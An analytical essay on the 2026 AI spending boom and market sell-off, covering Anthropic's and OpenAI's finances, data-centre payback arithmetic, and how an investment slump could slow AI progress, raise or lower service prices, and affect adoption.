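Some of the risk falls on people who have never bought AI shares. The Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, warns in *Brace for Impact* that financiers are repackaging data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*). The institute compares the practice to the mortgage lending that preceded the 2008 crisis.

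Forecasts for 2027 are even larger. Moody's expects the five companies and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion, which would leave them $163 billion short of cash. Nvidia, which sells the chips, forecast $1.3 trillion for the five largest. None of these figures is a company's own spending plan. Alphabet has said that its spending will rise significantly, while Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

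### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

Anthropic's finances are better documented than OpenAI's. The company submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but its half-year figures can be unaudited. OpenAI has not listed and publishes no full accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from unnamed sources.

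| Company and period | Revenue, $ billion | Operating result | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | Loss of about $8 billion | Prospectus, annual accounts |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 16.3 | Loss of $0.7 billion | Prospectus, half-year accounts |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 16.8 | Profit of 11% of revenue, after adjustments | Company figures reported by Bloomberg |
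| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | 10 | "Steep" loss, no figure | Wall Street Journal report |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Run rate of 50 a year | Not reported | Unnamed sources |

Headlines about Anthropic's losses gave much larger numbers. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that they could swap for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules.

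Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) says the company plans to spend $518 billion, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue, on computing and infrastructure "in coming year", but the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026) gives the period as ten years. About 80 per cent of the total is under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity.

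That fixed part averages about $41 billion a year, or roughly 60 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic could afford this if its sales hold up, but many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Including conditional agreements, Anthropic's commitments total up to $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

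OpenAI has less financial room. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, puts the company's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Paying for these evenly over four years would take about $188 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's run rate. OpenAI states that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, but its run rate barely changed over the next two months. The article's sources blame this largely on a weak reception for its newest model, GPT-6.2.

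### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some of the money that AI laboratories spend comes from the companies they buy from. *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, on the Bulgarian site Investor.bg, reported that Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans in late 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic after it committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all make AI chips, are backing Meta's share sale.

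Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit. But the $10 billion was its own money, so overall it has spent $3 billion and gained a stake in the laboratory. If shareholders expect the profit to recur and value the chipmaker at 20 times its profit, the deal adds $140 billion to its market value, ignoring tax and other costs.

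Demand looks stronger than it is if the laboratory could not have raised the money for the chips elsewhere. The supplier would also lose both a customer and an investment if the laboratory failed.

But the arrangement can be sound. A supplier may know the laboratory's prospects better than a bank does, and the laboratory may earn enough from its own customers to pay for the chips. Anthropic has earned enough so far. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and it had used little of its investors' money. OpenAI is still making operating losses, so its purchases depend more on investors.

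Order books can exaggerate demand in a similar way. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Those commitments are future sales for the three cloud companies, which order chips and lease buildings partly to meet them. A chipmaker's orders, a cloud company's contracts and a landlord's leases may therefore all depend on one forecast of how much people will pay to use Anthropic's models.

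### How much revenue would repay a year's spending?

A data centre's owner has to recover what it spent, with a return for its investors, before the equipment stops earning money. Suppose the four largest builders spend $730 billion in a year, the midpoint of their 2026 plans, and want to recover it over five years at a cost of capital of 10 per cent. Suppose also that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 per cent of revenue, leaving 60 per cent to repay the investment. The cost of capital and the share of revenue spent on running costs are assumptions, not company figures.

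yearly repayment = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here K is the sum invested, r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years.

- The yearly repayment is 730 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^(−5)), or $193 billion.
- At a margin of 60 per cent, this requires 193 / 0.60, or about $321 billion of revenue in each of the five years.

The companies would need $305 billion a year if their cost of capital were 8 per cent, and $389 billion if it were 18 per cent, about the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in late November.

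The useful life of the chips matters more. UDN reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's latest quarterly spending went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from half the year before. The table shows the yearly revenue needed, in billions of dollars, for three chip lives. The second column of figures assumes that a quarter of the money goes into buildings and other assets that last 20 years. The last column instead assumes that revenue from a chip falls by a third each year as better chips arrive, and gives the revenue needed in the first year.

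| Chip life | All spending repaid over the chip life | A quarter repaid over 20 years | First-year revenue if it falls by a third a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 489 | 403 | 678 |
| 5 years | 321 | 276 | 574 |
| 7 years | 250 | 223 | 544 |

If revenue is steady, keeping chips for seven years instead of five lowers the revenue needed by 22 per cent. If revenue falls by a third each year, keeping them longer lowers the revenue needed by only 5 per cent, because the chips earn so little in the two extra years.

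Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year, and adding OpenAI's run rate brings the total to about $117 billion. But the $321 billion is what data-centre owners need to receive, and laboratories have other costs. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, laboratories would need about $584 billion in revenue, five times what the two companies take in now, to pay data-centre owners $321 billion.

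The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the builders also use the equipment for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud revenue alone was $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39 per cent from a year earlier. But the builders also have to repay each new year of spending. Analysts expect the four companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, which would require another $457 billion a year on the same terms.

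A fivefold increase is possible, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Its growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, but at that quarterly rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. OpenAI's stalled sales are harder to reconcile with such a forecast.

### The fall from the October peak

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
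| 6 October | Nvidia's shares and the Nasdaq-100 reach record highs |
| Late October | Four of the largest builders lose nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting their results |
| 12 November | Nvidia's chief executive resigns |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading after selling at $83, and reach $115.10 |
| 20 November | Nvidia falls 14% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.3%; Anthropic closes at $88.91 |
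| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive, and its shares rise 31.5% |
| 24–25 November | Anthropic falls below its offer price; the Nasdaq-100 is briefly 20% below its record |
| 30 November | Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest close up to then |
| 4 December | Nvidia falls 7.8% and CoreWeave more than 11%; Anthropic rises 4.1% |

Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 per cent from 6 October to 20 November, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9 per cent and the S&P 500 fell 11.6 per cent. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent on 23 November, but that still left them 31 per cent below their 6 October level, and they lost a good part of the gain within two days.

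Khaleej Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 fall as Nvidia-driven AI rally unwinds* (2026) shows Anthropic's shares at $76 during trading on 24 November. They fell a little further the next day, but by 3 December they were 45 per cent above the offer price, and the following day they rose to about $125. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company raised $81 billion, while an earlier report gave $91 billion. One figure may include extra shares that the banks were allowed to sell.

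Lenders also became more selective. In late November, CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 18 per cent, the same as a five-year bond that pays 9 per cent interest and has fallen to about 72 cents on the dollar. Anthropic's lower-ranking debt was yielding about 8.5 per cent when Zvi wrote about its prospectus, even though its credit rating was just below investment grade.

The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4 per cent to 24,186.78 on 4 December, the latest close, but was slightly up on the week, according to The Standard's *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Oracle, whose major customers include OpenAI, fell more than 9 per cent to its lowest close since May 2023. The losses were mostly confined to technology, as The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most American shares rose.

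### Why the reported losses differ

How severe the fall looks depends on the starting date. The Nasdaq Composite lost only 3.8 per cent in November, according to TMTPost's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*, because much of its decline had come in October and it recovered in the last week of November. The S&P 500 was still up almost 7 per cent for the year on 4 December.

Chip shares show the widest gap between the fall from the peak and the gain for the year. According to one report, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was 45 per cent below its peak on 1 December, yet on 4 December it was 32 per cent higher than at the start of the year. These figures can both be right if the index peaked at about two and a half times its January level.

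Losses in dollars are also hard to compare or add up, because the reported totals cover different companies and periods. Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value between 6 October and 20 November. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cites a Financial Times calculation that industrial, utility and mining companies had lost $4.2 trillion since June, with those linked to data-centre construction hit hardest. Caterpillar, which makes gas generators for data centres, had lost 44 per cent of its value.

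### What investors were worried about

Doubts about returns come up most often in the reports. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* quotes Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, who attributes the whole autumn sell-off to fears that AI would earn less than hoped and that investment would then drop. News in December that OpenAI was missing its targets added to those fears. By then, OpenAI had cut its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it wanted from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

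Debt and interest rates made the doubts more damaging. Ten-year American government bonds yielded more than 5 per cent on 2 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends mixed; Nvidia weighs on Nasdaq*, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate the following week. Investors who can earn 5 per cent with almost no risk demand a higher return from a data centre.

Votes against new data centres in the November midterm elections and events at Nvidia also contributed to the fall, though both were less directly about profits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned, and the company delayed its quarterly filing with the American market regulator. Reuters also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the regulator was examining Nvidia's accounting.

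Huang's resignation can't explain the falls in October, or those at construction suppliers since June, because they began before he resigned. But his return added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value in a day, so uncertainty about who would run the company probably deepened its fall in November. High interest rates affect most companies, so they don't explain why Anthropic rose on 4 December while Oracle and CoreWeave fell. By then investors seemed to be judging each AI company by its own sales and debts. In NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*, Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting firm RSM US, describes the AI bubble as deflating rather than bursting.

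### Spending had not followed prices down

No investment slump had appeared by 4 December 2026. In late October the four largest builders left their plans for the year almost unchanged, and nobody had reported a large cut since. Suppliers were still taking more orders. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, and the company forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, according to the German market report *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). AMD's finance chief expects the company's revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). Moody's reports that manufacturers have sold almost all the memory they can make for AI systems in 2027 and 2028.

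Large American companies that buy AI services had also planned to spend more. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 73 per cent expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year. None planned a cut. If the executives were a random sample, the share of all such companies planning cuts was probably below 2 per cent. But PYMNTS did the survey from May to July, before share prices fell.

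In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020.

The 52 per cent is the share of managers who expect a cut, not the probability of one. A cut by at least one company is also more likely than a slump. If each of five companies had an independent 14 per cent chance of announcing a cut, the chance of at least one cut would be 1 − 0.86^5, or 53 per cent. A small cut by Oracle alone would prove these managers right, even if total spending kept rising.

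The spending figures are also older than the share prices. The latest complete quarter for the four largest builders ended on 30 September, six days before share prices peaked, and many of their contracts can't be cancelled, so a loss of confidence in October would take time to show up in their accounts. Alphabet has promised details of its 2027 spending with its fourth-quarter results. If it and the other builders cut their planned spending then, and late deliveries don't explain the cuts, that would be the first direct evidence of a slump.

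## What an investment slump would do to AI research, prices and use

If AI companies cut their spending sharply, laboratories would have less compute for research, the price of AI services would change, and some customers would have less money to spend on them. These effects would come at different times. A laboratory that can't raise money has to cut its experiments within months, while a cut in data-centre construction mostly reduces the compute available about two years later.

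### Does AI progress need investment to keep growing?

In a discussion of Todd's 2024 essay on AI share prices, one reader argued that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI has improved because growing investment has paid for exponential growth in compute and the number of researchers, so progress would slow even if investment only held steady. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, which was not limited by a shortage of money. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it.

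Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he thought share prices could crash without such a fall, because hyperscalers' income doesn't depend much on the economy. He has since qualified this, because companies now borrow to pay for much more of their compute and spend a larger part of their revenue on it.

Even a company with plenty of its own cash may cut spending after a crash. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, and its capital expenditure fell by 12 per cent, from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. That cut was small, but it contrasts sharply with the growth of AI compute, which had been increasing several-fold a year.

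Todd also pointed out that past investment has paid for much of the next growth in compute. Spending cuts made now might not affect models for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new investment. This persuaded the reader that a crash was less likely to start a spiral in which lower investment and weaker models reinforced each other.

Even without a slump, spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Kokotajlo estimated in a debate that the largest training run of 2020 cost $3 million to $5 million and that the cost of the largest run rose about 300-fold over the next five years. Another 300-fold increase would bring it to about $500 billion in 2030, which he thinks technology companies couldn't afford. If AI hasn't transformed the economy by then, he expects progress to slow and thinks AGI could take much longer.

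Other people who follow AI closely expect even a financial crisis to have only a modest effect on when dangerously capable AI arrives. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AGI, and a funding shortage wouldn't change that aim. Governments could also pay for the work. But even determined staff need chips. The argument is much stronger if the compute already under construction is enough to automate AI research, because a later slump would come too late to matter much.

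A crash could also be a reason to change a forecast without causing any delay. If share prices fell because AI agents proved unreliable, the fall would reflect bad news about the technology, whereas a fall caused by higher interest rates would be a reason to expect slower progress only because of the lost funding. Anyone who moves their AGI forecast later when AI shares crash should also have moved it earlier while the shares were rising.

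### Slower growth in compute may also slow better algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how much AI progress depends on growth in compute. They measured progress by METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. A × C is called effective compute, because a better algorithm has the same effect as more chips. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much running extra experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

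Compute therefore helps in two ways. More training compute improves the model directly, and more compute for experiments leads to better algorithms. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the model reduces to a simple rule:

future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon / past growth in compute)

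Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so halving it doubles the doubling time. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, its logarithmic rate would fall by a factor of 4.8 (ln 5 / ln 1.4), and METR's doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 21 months. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually almost stop.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line, and a slope of about 0.45 fitted both families well. At that slope, doubling training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 37 per cent longer.

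They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, as the old trend implies. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for the more reliable AI because more of the progress it needs would come after 2028.

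The results are sensitive to the shape of the line, which seemed to flatten slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. METR has also measured faster progress than the seven-month doubling time they used, so their estimates of the delays are more informative than their estimates of the dates.

The model's most questionable assumption is that compute, not people or AI researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a future in which AI quickly improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving compute growth then slows progress by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, apparently without faster growth in training compute, is evidence against the assumption. The acceleration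 would fit the model if it came from Anthropic using much more compute for experiments, but not if it came from AI starting to do the work of researchers.

### How long would a slump delay a milestone?

Suppose a milestone requires 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. This number is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure for AGI. Suppose also that without a slump, compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold every year.

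- Effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year.
- Reaching 10,000 takes ln 10,000 / ln 15 = 9.21 / 2.71, or 3.4 years.

Suppose compute stops growing for three years, and algorithms improve only twofold a year because laboratories can run fewer experiments. Suppose both then return to their earlier growth rates.

- After three years, effective compute is 2³ = 8 times its starting level.
- The remaining increase is 10,000 / 8 = 1,250-fold, which takes ln 1,250 / ln 15, or 2.6 years.
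- The total is 5.6 years, so the freeze causes a delay of 2.2 years.

If annual growth instead falls permanently to 1.4-fold for compute and twofold for algorithms, effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year, and the milestone takes ln 10,000 / ln 2.8, or 8.9 years. A company that spent the same amount every year would get slightly more than 1.4-fold growth in compute, since the computing power that the same money buys has recently risen by about 49 per cent a year.

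| Assumption | Years to the milestone | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| No slump: compute ×5, algorithms ×3 a year | 3.4 | – |
| Three-year freeze in compute, algorithms ×3 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Three-year freeze, algorithms ×2 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Three-year freeze, algorithms ×1.2 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Three-year freeze, algorithms ×2, then new chips replace the old ones at the same cost | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Permanent slowdown: compute ×2.5, algorithms ×3 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
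| Permanent slowdown: compute ×1.4, algorithms ×3 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Permanent slowdown: compute ×1.4, algorithms ×2 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| Permanent slowdown: compute ×1.4, algorithms ×1.26 | 16.3 | 12.9 |

The last row assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. If we count from December 2026, the milestone would arrive in spring 2030 without a slump, in summer 2032 after a three-year freeze with twofold algorithmic progress, and in early 2043 under the last row's assumptions.

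How long the slump lasts matters more than how suddenly it begins. The three-year freeze delays a milestone by 2.2 years whether it needs 10,000 times as much effective compute or a million times as much, because growth returns to its old rate after the freeze. A permanent slowdown causes a longer delay the further away the milestone is. If the milestone needs a millionfold increase, growth of 2.8-fold a year instead of 15-fold delays it by more than eight years.

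When the freeze starts can matter too. If data centres already under construction keep compute growing at the old rate for two years, effective compute rises 225-fold before the freeze begins. Any milestone that needs a smaller increase than that arrives on time, but one that needs a 10,000-fold increase still arrives 2.2 years late.

These calculations leave out the growing role of AI in research, which could make algorithms improve faster even during a slump. They also assume that growth would otherwise have stayed at fivefold, although limited power and chip supplies would probably have slowed it anyway. A slump that coincided with those shortages would cause less extra delay than the table suggests.

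### What earlier crashes did to inventors

Studies of earlier crashes have measured their effect on other kinds of invention. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, examined American start-ups that received venture capital, money from investors who buy stakes in young companies. Start-ups first funded in a hot market, when investors were backing many companies, were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were valued more highly on their first day of trading, and they had more patents, which later inventors cited more often.

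Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that the companies investors back in a boom are riskier and more original, not just worse. A new company usually needs several rounds of funding. In a boom, an investor can fund a small first experiment and expect others to fund the next stage if it works. In a slump, even a promising company may fail to find its next investor, so investors avoid funding it in the first place.

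A slump could do the most harm to start-ups trying new kinds of AI model. If today's methods turned out to have a limit, losing that research could delay progress more than a smaller training run at OpenAI would. But the effect would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the discoveries that unfunded companies would have made.

*Crisis Innovation* (2020), by Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti, is more reassuring. It compares parts of the United States where the Great Depression caused more and less financial distress. In the worse-hit areas, patents from independent inventors, then the largest source of inventions, fell suddenly and stayed down. But the average quality of the remaining patents rose so much that total later citations did not measurably fall. Some inventors also moved to established firms, which suffered less.

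AI researchers who lost their jobs at start-ups could similarly move to Google or Microsoft. But training a large model today takes far more equipment than an inventor needed in the 1930s. If big companies also cut their compute, researchers who moved there still couldn't run some of their experiments.

### AI services could become cheaper or more expensive

The effect on prices depends on whether the slump starts with customers or investors. If customers buy less AI than data-centre owners expected, chips stand idle and owners charge less to rent them out. If investors stop funding data centres while customers still want more AI, the shortage of 2026 gets worse and prices rise.

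For example, suppose capacity grows by half in a year while demand for AI work at current prices doubles. Customers would want a third more work than the data centres could supply, so prices would have to rise until they gave up a quarter of what they wanted. The Bank of England has warned that long chains of reasoning could make some AI agents too expensive for widespread use. If so, customers would probably give up agents before simple chatbots.

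The end of subsidised prices may matter less for paying customers than it seems. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $0.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. It could have covered that loss by charging about 4 per cent more, if no customers had left, or by spending less on research. OpenAI has steeper losses and many free users, so it would be more likely to limit free use or show more advertising.

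A glut could reduce prices by much more. Compute and infrastructure took 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year. If those costs halved, a company with the same accounts could cut its prices by about 27 per cent without changing its operating result. But Anthropic has fixed contracts for about four-fifths of its planned compute spending. If only the remaining fifth halved in cost, the company could cut prices by just 5 or 6 per cent.

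If a slump lowered the price of renting chips, a new company could rent them at that price and run an open-weight model. Customers would benefit, but older laboratories might lose them while still owing for compute they had contracted at higher prices. The European Central Bank (ECB) listed competition from cheaper models among the risks to AI companies in its November 2026 review, according to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg. The ECB also estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026. Those contracts would keep some construction going in a slump, but they could also bankrupt a company whose sales fell.

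Customers could suffer more if an AI laboratory failed than if a data-centre owner did, because a new owner can keep the data centre's chips running. A programmer can switch to another model in an afternoon, but a hospital that has tested one model on its own patients would have to repeat the tests on a replacement. It couldn't run the old model itself unless the laboratory or its creditors released the parameters. Supplier failures would therefore do the most damage in fields where AI was already slow to spread.

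### How a crash could reach customers' budgets

Most companies that use AI don't own AI shares or build data centres. A crash would affect them mainly by making loans more expensive and reducing what their customers spend.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, models a hypothetical crash that begins when investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits. American shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, the dollar stays weaker, and the extra interest that companies pay above government rates rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive corporate borrowing causes about half of the fall, and lower share prices cause about 36 per cent.

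A company that borrowed £10 million in that scenario would pay £350,000 more in interest a year. Even if it thought AI was useful, it might delay a project that needed money now and would save money only later.

The Bank of England expects British banks to withstand a shock of this size because they have already passed tests based on worse shocks. But in the scenario, markets for American and British government bonds keep working well, and the Bank acknowledges that the consequences could be more serious if those markets did not. Expectations of faster growth from AI make government debts look easier to repay, so disappointment about AI could also raise governments' borrowing costs.

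Share prices fell much less in autumn 2026 than in the scenario. By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6 per cent from its level on 6 October. If output falls in proportion to share prices, a lasting fall of that size would take about 0.2 percentage points off British output. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank had seen only limited effects on other markets by its November review. A fall in AI shares in July had not spread to core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

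The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is more concerned about investment itself. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* cites estimates that AI investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. That contribution would end if investment stopped rising, and a fall in investment would reduce growth directly. The BIS also warns that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden loss of financing and a "protracted investment bust", as quoted by American Banker. In the BIS's models, competition makes a bust more likely because it pushes companies to keep investing, possibly until the costs exceed the total payoff.

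*AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), puts American spending on data centres and factories for computing equipment at about 0.8 per cent of economic output. Halving that spending would directly reduce output by about 0.4 per cent. The United States would lose less to the extent that the equipment was imported, but countries such as South Korea would lose exports. Five firms earned 43 per cent of South Korea's export income in the first quarter of 2026. The bulletin doesn't estimate the total loss, which would also depend on credit and household spending.

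ECB staff argued in an August 2026 blog post that AI shares are likely to fall at some point even if the technology succeeds. One of their two explanations is Pástor and Veronesi's theory that investors demand higher returns when a risk affects the whole economy. The other is that investors have become overconfident. Losses could be more severe in that case, according to Wilkins (2026) in *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming*.

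Euro-area households hold about €440 billion of American technology shares, mostly through funds, according to an ECB figure cited in Business Standard's *Why AI stocks could crash even if AI succeeds*. If many people withdrew their money at once, the funds would have to sell other assets too, which could spread a fall in technology shares to those assets.

A 45 per cent fall would cost those households about €200 billion. If they cut annual spending by 3 cents for each euro lost, which is an assumption and not the ECB's figure, their spending would fall by €6 billion, or less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the euro area's output. On the same assumption, the $20 trillion loss that Gita Gopinath estimated for American households would cut their spending by $600 billion, or about 2 per cent of American output. AI companies that sell mainly to Americans would therefore be much more exposed to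 a fall in spending than those that sell mainly to Europeans, unless credit or fund sales spread the damage.

The BIS also describes a way for AI investment to fade without a crash in share prices. Companies replace workers with AI, but those workers were also customers. If too much of the income goes to the owners of AI, who spend a smaller share of it than workers do, companies may not expect enough sales to pay for the next round of automation. In the BIS's simulation, growth first rises above its usual 2 per cent a year and later falls below it. This result depends on uncertain assumptions, such as how much innovation relies on consumer spending, but the slump would last much longer than those in most AI scenarios.

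### New projects would probably suffer before existing ones

A company that already uses AI heavily has good reason to keep paying for it in a recession. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the main AI tool cost $856 per developer each month, or about $10,300 a year. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, the tool pays for itself once it makes developers about 7 per cent more productive. Even the stricter estimates of the gain, 14 to 18 per cent, are at least twice that. However, those estimates were not statistically significant, and they counted batches of code instead of sales. A company short of money might keep the tool and employ fewer developers.

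Starting a new project is harder because the costs come before the benefits, as in the productivity J-curve. A company struggling to repay its loans may not be able to wait for those benefits as a healthy one can.

If this is right, deployment in offices that already use AI could keep growing through a slump while adoption slowed among small firms and hospitals. Cheap chips would help only a little, because renting them is often a small part of the cost of reorganising. But a recession could speed up adoption in some places. For example, a call centre that was about to cut wages anyway might try AI sooner than planned.

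Surveys from before the crash can't show which effect is stronger. Better evidence would come from companies whose loans happened to fall due just after interest rates rose. If they cut AI spending much more than similar companies with later repayment dates, credit would be an important limit on deployment.

### Could governments replace the lost money?

Governments might support AI through a slump to avoid losing a military or economic advantage. The Chinese government could keep funding its laboratories while American investors withdrew, which would put pressure on the United States to respond.

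Current military contracts are small compared with private spending. In mid-2025 the American Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1 per cent of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026. If those four companies halved that spending, replacing it would cost about $365 billion a year, or roughly 40 per cent of the American defence budget.

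Keeping one laboratory's research going would cost much less than saving the data-centre industry. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including what it used to serve customers. A full year at that rate would cost about $18 billion, or 2 per cent of the US defence budget. A government could therefore preserve much of the research at one or two leading laboratories even if it let data-centre companies fail. It might also ask the laboratories to put military uses first, which would do little for a clinic or a small business.

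Governments would have to find the money at a difficult time. The Bank of England warns that rising public debts have left them less able to respond to shocks, and disappointment about AI could make their borrowing more expensive. Military funding has not always been steady either. DARPA cut its AI spending in the late 1980s. Support is most likely to last if officials still believe that AI is close to a major advance. If investors pulled out because the models had stopped improving, governments would have much the same reason to stop paying.
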